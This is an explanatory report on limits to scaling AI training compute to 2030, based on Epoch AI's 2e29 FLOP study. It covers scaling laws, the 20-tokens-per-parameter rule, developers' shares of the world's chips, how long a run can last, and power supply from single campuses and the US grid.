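# Can AI training keep growing? Power, chips, data and latency as limits on scaling to 2030

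## The question, the units and the argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT run on neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the network to predict each piece of a very large body of text and other data from what came before. After each batch of predictions, a training program adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. One training run for a leading model uses tens of thousands of specialized chips for months. The computation used in the largest runs has grown about four- to fivefold a year, a pace that multiplies it at least a thousandfold in five years. Whether this growth can continue until 2030 depends partly on how much electricity a developer can obtain, how many chips factories can make, how much data exists to learn from, and how quickly signals pass between chips.

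Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on trends in AI, concluded in an August 2024 study that a training run of 2e29 FLOP will likely be feasible by 2030. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and 2e29 means 2 × 10^29. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably took about 2e25 FLOP, one ten-thousandth as much.

Developers pursue such growth because larger training runs have so far produced predictably better models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and tracked the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In their fit, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11 percent, provided that model size and data also grow. That is a modest gain for so much more computation, as *From Approximation to Emergence*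 (2026) points out, and the fit may not hold far outside the range of the experiments. Still, it lets a developer estimate the gain before paying for it. Developers also face competition. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, leading models hold only small leads, so a company that stopped improving would find its advantage hard to keep. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

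### FLOP, chips, parameters and tokens

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train one model. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and multiplying that speed by the time the chip runs gives the compute it delivers.

The usual benchmark for chip speed is Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time of the 2024 study. It performs about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 2e15 FLOP/s with less precise 8-bit numbers. Because Google, Amazon and others also design AI chips, Epoch AI converts every stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its total speed at 16-bit precision. For example, 100,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips come to about 66,000 H100-equivalents.

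No cluster runs at full speed, since chips spend part of their time waiting for one another. Epoch AI assumes chips average about 40 percent of their peak speed. At that rate, 16 million H100s working with 8-bit numbers for six months would deliver 2e29 FLOP. Doing the same computation in three months would require twice as many chips.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model's network. Tokens are the pieces, mostly words and fragments of words, that software cuts text into before the network reads it. The 16.2 billion words that Kaplan and colleagues used became 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token. Epoch AI uses 0.75 in its table of models.

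A simple formula ties these quantities together:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. The backward pass works out how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to six. This count leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage, which Kaplan and colleagues show is a small share of the total unless the passages are very long relative to the size of the network.

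Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters. The token count includes repeated text, so training on the same text five times takes five times as much compute as training on it once. Our World in Data (2026), by contrast, defines the size of a training dataset as the number of distinct examples.

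### The rule of 20 tokens per parameter

A developer with a fixed budget of compute can train a large network on little data or a small one on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best split. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

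E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for having too few tokens. Both penalties shrink with diminishing returns, so the best split of compute is where one percent more parameters and one percent more tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. The exponents α and β are nearly equal, so parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should make each about 3.2 times larger.

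The resulting ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. To test it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They called the new model Chinchilla, and the ratio is now known by that name too. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

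The rule converts an amount of data into an amount of compute. Suppose a developer has 500 trillion tokens, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for the text on the indexed web. (The study's summary gives the figure in words, but its calculation uses tokens.) Dividing by 20 gives 25 trillion parameters, so the training compute is 6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion, or 7.5e28 FLOP. Because parameters grow along with tokens, compute rises with the square of the data, so thirty times more text supports nine hundred times more compute. By the same rule, a training run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens.

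The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up under two close checks. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found an error in one of the three methods used to derive it. The fitting software had stopped too early, and the published equation implied about 70 tokens per parameter. Their corrected fit gave about 20, in line with the other two methods. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent and showed that the ratio stays near 20 under every interpretation.

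The ratio may not stay constant at much larger scales. Two 2026 papers reach different answers from the same collection of training runs, Farseer. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds that the best model size grows with the square root of compute, which would keep the ratio fixed. *Skaling* (2026) finds that the best ratio falls by roughly a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute. If that is right, a run of 2e29 FLOP would need fewer tokens than the rule suggests, and data would be less of an obstacle. But *Skaling* extrapolates only to 2e25 FLOP, and Hoffmann and colleagues warned of "significant uncertainty" in projecting across many orders of magnitude. Chinchilla's budget was about 350,000 times smaller than 2e29 FLOP.

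A bigger complication, which works in the opposite direction, is that developers often depart from the rule. It minimizes the loss for a given training budget but ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often train a smaller model on far more data than the rule prescribes, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve to users. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) compares 257 models and reports a median of 210 tokens per parameter among ordinary models with 10 to 100 billion parameters, and 1,640 per active parameter among mixtures of experts. At 200 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens would support only 7.5e27 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the worked example. The very largest models may stay closer to 20, since the ratio among ordinary models drops steeply with size. Epoch AI acknowledges that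 such "overtraining" could exhaust the data sooner but sets the matter aside for simplicity. The rule is therefore best read as a conversion rate between data and compute, one that would overstate how much compute the data can support if developers keep their present habits.

### What "feasible" means

In the 2024 study, a training run is technically feasible by 2030 if one developer could obtain the power, chips and data it needs by then and finish the run within two to nine months. The estimates allow for expansion that suppliers have planned or that past trends make credible. Each range that Epoch AI gives is meant to contain the true value with 80 percent probability.

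A feasible training run may still be unaffordable, if no company or government can raise the money. Epoch AI puts the price of the chips for a run of 2e29 FLOP in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The run may also be unprofitable, since the finished model might never earn that back. Even a run that is feasible, affordable and profitable may not happen, because the people in charge may prefer to use the chips for something else or may think the model too dangerous to build. For example, after 1972 the United States still knew how to land people on the Moon and could have paid for more landings, but they were not expected to make a profit, and nobody made another for at least half a century.

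The line between feasible and affordable is less sharp than in these definitions, because every forecast of power or chip supply already assumes that utilities and manufacturers will invest. Epoch AI adds that a buyer willing to pay for new power stations and plan three to five years ahead could obtain significantly more power than it estimates. In the study, "feasible" therefore means feasible if supply expands roughly as suppliers and analysts expected in 2024. An all-out national effort might expand supply further.

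### Ceilings and the binding constraint

A baker has flour for 40 loaves, yeast for 25 and enough oven time for 60. Each figure is a ceiling, meaning the number of loaves that input would allow if the other inputs were unlimited. The baker can make only 25 loaves because yeast has the lowest ceiling, which makes it the binding constraint. More flour or a second oven would not increase output, but more yeast would increase it up to 40 loaves, when flour would become the binding constraint.

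Epoch AI treats training runs in the same way. For each of the four limits, it estimates the largest run, in FLOP, that this limit alone would permit by 2030. The lowest of these ceilings determines the largest feasible run. Unlike in the bakery, nobody knows the quantities in advance, so each ceiling is a range. Because the ranges overlap, we can only say how likely each limit is to be the lowest.

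### The argument in premises

Epoch AI explains the size of its headline figure, 2e29 FLOP, by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-2, from 2019, took about 2e21 FLOP to train, and GPT-4 took about 2e25, ten thousand times more. A run of 2e29 FLOP would repeat that increase. Epoch AI also suggests that the resulting advance in ability might be as drastic as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. On the curve of Kaplan and colleagues, each ten-thousand-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 37 percent, so the second increase lowers it by less in absolute terms. How much ability would improve as a result is an open question, but the case for feasibility does not depend on the answer.

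That case has the following form:

1. Growth at the recent trend, about fourfold a year, takes the largest training run to about 2e29 FLOP by 2030.
2. One developer can obtain enough electric power for a run of that size.
3. Manufacturers can make enough AI chips, and one developer can secure a large enough share of them.
4. Enough useful training data exists, or developers can produce it.
5. Communication delays leave enough time to complete the run within months.
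6. A run of 2e29 FLOP is therefore technically feasible by 2030, if someone pays for it.

The later sections test these premises against what has happened up to late 2026, and then take up the condition about money.

The premise about growth only sets the target. If growth slowed, a run of 2e29 FLOP could still be feasible in 2030, although no developer would be on course to attempt it. The conclusion depends on the premises about power, chips, data and delays all being true at once, since a developer cannot use extra chips without the power to run them. The argument also needs an unlisted assumption that no other physical limit prevents a run of 2e29 FLOP. Epoch AI mentions one possible limit in a note: chips can sit idle until numbers arrive from memory. On current hardware, it expects this to limit training sooner than the communication delays it models.

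## How large training runs have become and what one run can claim

The largest model released by the time of the 2024 study was probably Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took about 5e25 FLOP to train. If training compute grows fourfold each year for six years, it will increase by a factor of 4^6, or 4,096, and reach about 2e29 FLOP in 2030.

Small differences in the growth rate compound over six years. Threefold annual growth would give 3.6e28 FLOP in 2030, and fivefold would give 7.8e29, about twenty times as much. Fourfold is on the cautious side of the historical record. Epoch AI recommends four- to fivefold a year as the baseline for forecasts, before any allowance for bottlenecks. For frontier language models, those among the largest at their release, it now estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

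### Runs since 2024

At first the largest runs stayed ahead of the projection. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates took more than 1e26 FLOP to train. Its successor, Grok 4, released in July, took about 5e26 FLOP, two and a half times what fourfold growth implies for 2025. Other developers seem to have been well behind. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5e26, though it calls the second figure speculative. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. So most of the evidence that the trend continued through 2025 comes from one company.

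The public record largely ends with Grok 4. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, although the projection implies 8e26 FLOP for 2026, or about 1.3e27 at the fivefold rate. A contributor to an online forum discussion, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, guesses that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, took 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, or perhaps slightly more. That would be roughly 2e26 to 5e26 FLOP. This excludes reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks with checkable answers. That stage may have added a comparable amount.

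Better estimates are hard to make because outsiders often lack the figures they need. When Epoch AI knows a model's parameters and tokens, or how many chips trained it and for how long, it can calculate the training compute directly. For many closed models it has neither set of figures, so it infers the compute from scores on standard tests, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. When Epoch AI checked this method against known values, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That equals about seven months of growth at fourfold a year, which would be tolerable for checking a trend over several years. But the method does not work for reasoning models, which gain part of their score from computation done while answering a question. It also overstates the training compute of newer models, because better training methods now produce the same score with less compute.

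We can still check the trend indirectly by looking at hardware. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. The largest one Epoch AI listed in September 2026 was built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, and has the computing capacity of roughly 700,000 H100s. Using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak speed, it could complete a run of 8e26 FLOP in less than three weeks. A developer could easily have kept to the trend in 2026, but we do not know whether any did.

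The 2030 target of 2e29 FLOP is 400 times the 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. If Grok 4 were still the largest run at the end of 2026, training compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year for four years to reach the target, a rate within the historical range.

### One developer's share of the world's chips

How large a run could be depends on how much of the total supply a developer can devote to it, and for how long:

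compute of the run ≈ total capacity × developer's share × fraction used for the run × duration

Total capacity here means the speed that all AI chips together actually achieve. In 2024, Epoch AI put the two middle factors at a combined 26 percent and used this figure for both power and chips. It estimated that between 1.5 and 3.5 million H100-equivalents existed at the start of 2024. Google had the most, with 0.4 to 1.4 million, or about a third. Epoch AI then assumed that the leading developer would use 80 percent of its chips for training. Multiplying 33 percent by 80 percent gives 26 percent, with a range of 16 to 40 percent.

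The estimate of a third looks too high for the years since, because it counts all the chips a company owns, and Google uses many of its chips for other purposes. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google's share of the world's AI compute at about a quarter, but about half of that goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers and also runs Google's own models for businesses. Google DeepMind, which trains Google's leading models, shares the rest with uses such as recommendation systems. OpenAI owns very few chips, but it may have had more available to use than DeepMind did.

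Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many AI chips each of five leading developers was using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents. By then, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. The last column divides each developer's central estimate by the total sold and by the total in operation.

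| Developer | Million H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Share of operating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | 10–13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | 4–5% |
| All five | 6.13 | 38–51% |

The figure for OpenAI is the most certain of the large ones. OpenAI disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to convert that capacity into a number of chips, using the mix of chip models Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending gives almost the same figure, 1.64 million. The figures for DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because they depend on how the parent companies divide their chips internally.

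So the largest developer had well under half the share that the 2024 study assumed, but its share may grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's roughly tripled. If both rates continued, OpenAI's share would rise by a third each year and pass 33 percent between late 2028 and early 2030. That assumes other users accept a smaller share. Long-term contracts already commit much of the world's capacity, but a developer with enough revenue can sometimes still obtain some of it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI. Once a developer's share can rise no further, its compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

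### Research, users and the final run

Epoch AI's figure of 80 percent for training comes from a simple argument. A developer that wants to get the most from its compute should spend about as much on running a model for users as it spent on training it. Suppose it trained its 2029 model with one unit of compute. In 2030 it needs one unit to serve that model, and if training grows fourfold, it needs four units to train the next one. Training then takes four units out of five. (The explanation in the study's appendix says three quarters at one point, but the 80 percent follows from the ratio of four to one.)

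In practice, developers have used a larger share of their compute to serve users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and users in 2025, after giving more of it to research in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, so about 60 percent went to research.

If OpenAI had stopped every experiment at the end of 2025 and put the half of its computing capacity used for research into one training run, that run would have had 5 to 7.5 percent of the world's operating capacity, about a quarter of the 26 percent in the 2024 study. This fourfold error amounts to one year of growth at the trend rate. At the usual 40 percent of peak speed, the run's roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents would have delivered 1.1e28 FLOP in six months, about twenty times the compute of Grok 4 and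 about one-eighteenth of the 2030 target.

No leading developer is known to use its chips in this way, because research also includes small-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that are never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion research budget in 2024, or 9.6 percent. It also covers MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their research spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. To price the final runs, Denain and Wu divided each model's estimated FLOP by the realistic speed of a chip to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. This put the final runs' share at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to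 about 12 percent without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain.

These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a higher share of the FLOP because they keep chips busier than experiments do. Only one of the three companies is at the frontier, where the need for experiments may be greatest.

A final run can also use most of a developer's chips while it lasts and still take a small share of the year's compute. A developer that put 80 percent of its research chips on a final run for six weeks would have spent about 9 percent of the year's research compute on it, which is close to OpenAI's figure for 2024. If the same run lasted six months, it would take 40 percent, and the developer would have to give up many of the experiments it now considers worth running. In a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic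 researcher Sholto Douglas says that developers use these experiments to make sure their methods are right before they commit to a long and costly run. Grok 4 may be an example of what happens otherwise. Testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that xAI's methods were less advanced.

The 26 percent is best read as what a developer might devote to a single training run in 2030 if its share of the world's chips keeps growing and it puts most other work aside. Every run so far has probably used a far smaller share.

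### How long a run can last

Developers have also made runs larger by training for longer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, for 72 days, and GPT-4 probably took about 100. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020.

This cannot continue for many more years, because a developer that starts early has to work with older chips and methods. Suppose the release date is fixed and the developer chooses when to begin. If chips and training methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of d years achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

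d × e^(−g × d)

The first factor grows with the length of the run, and the second shrinks because a longer run has to start with older technology. Their product is largest when the duration d equals 1/g, where g is the combined rate of improvement in algorithms and hardware. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the best duration 1/1.4 years, or 8.6 months. A longer run would produce a worse model than an 8.6-month run that started later and finished on the same date.

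The best duration for a training run depends mostly on the pace of algorithmic progress, which is hard to measure. If algorithms improved only twofold a year, it would be about twelve months. Epoch AI gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, training time reaches this limit around May 2027, but because both the trend and the limit are uncertain, the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

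Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts total growth in training compute since 2020 at 4.8-fold a year. Longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, so if runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to 4.8 / 1.4, or about 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of all scaling to duration, which would leave only 2.8-fold, but that is hard to reconcile with its own rates, because 1.4-fold is closer to a fifth of 4.8-fold on a logarithmic scale. If the total rate is only fourfold, as in the 2024 projection, 2.9-fold remains.

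The table shows how this changes the projection if the limit arrives in 2027. The first three rows start from 5e25 FLOP in 2024.

| Growth of the largest run | FLOP in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fourfold a year throughout | 2.0e29 |
| Fourfold until 2027, then 2.9-fold | 7.5e28 |
| 4.8-fold until 2027, then 3.4-fold | 2.2e29 |
| Grok 4 still the largest at the end of 2026, then 3.4-fold | 6.9e28 |

If training runs stop getting longer, growth at the fourfold rate reaches the target of 2e29 FLOP about a year late. At the faster rate that Epoch AI has since measured, the largest run still reaches the target in 2030. The last row combines the limit on run length with the least favorable reading of the public record, and in that case the largest run reaches only a third of the target.

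These projections describe what developers will do if the other sources of growth continue at their past pace. The limit on duration does not lower the ceilings in the 2024 study, which already assume runs of two to nine months. Training compute could still grow at the old pace if developers increased the number or speed of the chips in a run by an additional factor of 1.4 each year. To do so, they could build large data centers faster, add new chips while a run is under way, or spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5. But adding chips raises the power a run needs at any moment, which lengthening the run does not.

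## Power: how many gigawatts a training run needs and can get

All the chips in a training run need electricity at the same time, so a developer has to secure enough power capacity before it can start. Power capacity is the greatest load its data centers can draw, measured in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, and gigawatts (GW), or billions. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

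### From 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts

Epoch AI's 2024 study starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Servers, networking, cooling and power distribution bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so the run needed 27 MW, about as much as 23,000 American households use on average. Epoch AI later estimated that a whole facility draws 2.5 times as much power as its chips, which is close to the ratio here.

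A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. With the same chips running for the same 72 days, it would need 136 GW, more than a quarter of what all American power stations generated on average in 2023. Epoch AI expects three changes to reduce this by a factor of 24. More efficient chips contribute a factor of 4, since the FLOP/s that a chip delivers per watt grew about 1.28-fold a year from 2010 to 2024. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers contributes a factor of 2. Training for three times as long, about 216 days, contributes the rest:

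27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

Longer training doesn't save energy, but it lowers the power needed because fewer chips have to run at once. If developers kept their runs to 100 days, reaching the target would take about 12 GW. The switch to 8-bit numbers is also uncertain. DeepSeek and Nvidia have trained models at least partly in that format, but less precise numbers can make training less effective. Without the doubling expected from the switch, the run would need about 11 GW.

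Chip efficiency is easier to check, because Epoch AI estimates both the power and the computing capacity of large data centers. Its power figures are for "IT power", which includes chips, servers and networking but not cooling and other overhead. In September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis had 139 MW of IT power for 100,000 H100s, or 1,390 watts each. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, needs about 840 watts per H100-equivalent. Hyperion, a campus Meta is building in Louisiana, is projected to need about 450 watts per H100-equivalent at the start of 2028.

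If Hyperion performs as projected, efficiency will have tripled in a little over three years, growing about 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same rate for AI hardware in general, well above the 28 percent in the 2024 study. A 216-day run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 7 GW, including cooling, on chips like Hyperion's, and perhaps only 4 GW on chips two years newer. No developer will have only the newest chips, so 6 GW still looks like a reasonable estimate.

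A newer forecast gives a higher figure. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute prepared with Epoch AI, puts the largest training run of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. It uses a simple relation between growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

Training compute has grown about 4-fold a year, the duration of runs 1.26-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold. Dividing the first rate by the other two implies that power grew 2.27-fold a year, close to the 2.2-fold observed since 2018. For the years to 2030, EPRI assumes that compute grows 4.2-fold a year and efficiency 33 to 52 percent, where the higher figure includes the switch to 8-bit numbers. It expects duration to grow only 10 to 20 percent a year, as runs approach their practical limit. Drawing many combinations at random from these ranges gives power growth of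 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year, starting from about 100 MW in early 2025.

The two estimates are closer than they look, because most of the difference comes from the size of the run. Their efficiency assumptions are similar. The 2024 study assumes an eightfold gain over six years, which is 41 percent a year, the middle of EPRI's range. EPRI puts Grok-3, the largest run of early 2025, at about 4e26 FLOP. If runs grow 4.2-fold a year from there, the largest in 2030 will use at least 4e29 FLOP, twice the target of 2e29 FLOP. A run of the target size would need no more than half as much power, or about 2 to 8 GW. A third estimate, by Epoch AI, extends the trend in AI supercomputers, whose power use has doubled every year, and puts the largest one in 2030 at 9 GW.

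EPRI's figures estimate how much power developers would want if past trends continued. EPRI did not model how much they could get, and it is unsure whether a 10 GW training run will be feasible by 2030, even if spread across several sites.

### What one campus could supply

In 2024, Epoch AI expected the largest campus of 2030 to have between 1 and 5 GW of power. Near the low end, Amazon already had a campus in Pennsylvania with a contract for up to 960 MW from the nuclear plant next door. At the high end, the press reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a campus that would grow to 5 GW by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility company, said that sites for 1 GW existed but a 5 GW site would be hard to find.

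Supplying a single campus with much more than 5 GW looked difficult, whether the power came from a neighboring plant or from the grid. The United States has at least 27 power plants larger than 2.5 GW, the largest of them 6.8 GW, but long-term contracts already commit much of their output. The most recent plants above 3 GW took about five years to build. On the grid, the country's largest concentration of data centers is in Northern Virginia, where nearly 300 of them had a combined capacity of about 5 GW. Epoch AI estimated that the region might reach 10 GW by 2030, in which case a single 10 GW campus would use as much power as all the data centers there.

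A campus of 1 to 5 GW would support a run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. The target of 2e29 is only just within this range. Epoch AI calculates that a 5 GW campus would need more than 300 days to reach it, which exceeds the study's nine-month limit for a run. The 6 GW estimate implies a slightly shorter time of eight to nine months. Either way, a developer with one campus would need the largest one that seemed possible in 2024, and would have to use all of it for most of a year.

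### What the whole country could supply

A developer can get more power by splitting a run among data centers in several regions, if the centers can exchange results quickly enough. To estimate how much, Epoch AI started with the total capacity of American data centers, which used a little over 20 GW on average in 2024. Data centers draw only about 40 to 60 percent of their rated capacity on average, so the total capacity was between 33 and 50 GW. Epoch AI used 40 GW as its estimate.

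Forecasts by utilities and analysts suggested that data center power capacity would grow about 15 percent a year, reaching 90 GW in 2030. Uses other than AI, such as websites and cloud storage, took about 37 GW in 2024. If they grow by 8 percent a year, they will need 60 GW in 2030, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as AI data centers had at the end of 2023. If one training run gets 26 percent of that, the share used in the study, the best-supplied developer could use about 8 GW.

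This is more than the 6 GW the target requires and would support a run of nearly 3e29 FLOP. But the estimate depends on subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. If total capacity grew by 10 percent a year instead of 15, only about 11 GW would remain for AI, of which one run could use 3 GW. At 20 percent, almost 60 GW would remain, and one run could use 15 GW. Epoch AI's range for one run is 2 to 45 GW. After also allowing for uncertainty in chip efficiency and training duration, Epoch AI estimates that the largest run power would allow is 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

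The subtraction also assumes that ordinary uses get their power first. If AI is more profitable, cloud companies could give it some of the capacity intended for other customers. The estimate leaves out other countries, although OpenAI's planned site in the United Arab Emirates alone is due to have about 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028.

### What developers have built since 2024

AI capacity has grown faster than this calculation implied. Reaching 30 GW in 2030 would require growth of about 47 percent a year from the end of 2023. EPRI compared forecasts based on chip production, investment plans and industry data and found that most implied growth of 60 to 70 percent a year from 2025. Growth at that rate would give the United States more than 50 GW of AI capacity in 2030 and the world more than 100 GW.

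Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity by the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The capacity in operation was probably lower, because the estimate is based on chip sales and only 60 to 80 percent of the chips sold by then were running. Estimates of the American share range from half to three quarters. Together, these figures suggest that the United States had between 9 and 18 GW in operation, or 30 to 60 percent of the 2024 study's projection for 2030.

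Construction of data centers of all kinds is also keeping up with the study's forecast. BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed* counts 15.9 GW under construction in the United States. If these projects take about two years, they will add 8 GW a year, about the pace needed to go from 40 to 90 GW in six years.

A developer may not need 26 percent of AI capacity either. OpenAI's research share at the end of 2025 was 5 to 7.5 percent of the world's operating capacity. The same share of 100 GW would be 5 to 7.5 GW, about what the target requires if all of it went to one run.

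The largest individual sites have grown even faster. The table combines Epoch AI's September and November 2026 estimates of IT power.

| Date | Largest AI data center | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 |
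| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |
| November 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 |
| Early 2027 (planned) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 |
| Early 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 1,632 |
| March 2028 (planned) | Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,925 |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 |

The IT power of the largest AI data center grew 2.3-fold a year between August 2024 and June 2026, doubling about every ten months. Its computing capacity grew faster because chips also became more efficient. A 6 GW data center has about 5 GW of IT power, nearly five times the current record. If power keeps growing at this rate, the largest data center would reach that size in late 2028.

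The planned sites suggest a slower pace. The three due in 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts, and a curve fitted to both past and planned sites shows power growing only 1.5-fold a year after 2026. At that rate, the largest site would reach 5 GW of IT power in autumn 2030, too late to finish a seven-month run that year.

Epoch AI considers the evidence for this slowdown weak. The trend rests on six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record, and any one estimate of power could easily be off by a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI also lists a planned site only once construction has started, but the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to its *AI data centers*. A campus that opens in the second half of 2028 may therefore be missing from the list. On the other hand, planned dates can slip. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle's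 next expansion later that month, but by September it had moved the date to October.

No planned site could supply 6 GW alone, but one developer might have that much across several. OpenAI shares Fairwater Wisconsin with Microsoft and uses the Abilene site, which had 824 MW in November 2026. It is also due to use 1,750 MW at Project Jupiter in New Mexico by 2028. Together the three sites would have 4.8 GW of IT power, or roughly 6 to 7 GW with cooling and other overhead. In 216 days they could complete about 9e28 FLOP with chips as efficient as those at Abilene, or 1.6e29, close to the target, with chips like those planned for Hyperion. To use all of this power for one training run, OpenAI would have to take over Microsoft's part of Fairwater, stop serving users from all three sites and make them work as one. Much of the power is also still only planned, and the New Mexico site had no computing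 capacity in operation when Epoch AI checked in February 2026.

### Can the grid keep up?

Many analysts nevertheless think electricity will hold AI back. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. CSIS emphasizes "speed-to-power", meaning how quickly a new data center can obtain electricity.

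*Why American data centers can't plug in*, published by Works in Progress, reports that ERCOT, the grid operator that supplies 90 percent of Texas's electricity, forecasts a power shortfall in the summer of 2028. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet the demand it expected.

New power supply for data centers is slow to arrive. A new transmission line typically takes about ten years. In 2024, new plants waited an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid, and the transformers that change the voltage could take two years to arrive.

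Neighbors and competitors may also object. When Amazon sought 960 MW from the nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to hold it to the 300 MW it was already buying. They argued that a customer connected directly to a plant avoids paying its share of grid costs. In Memphis, xAI used gas generators while it waited for a larger grid connection, and faced a legal challenge for running turbines without permits.

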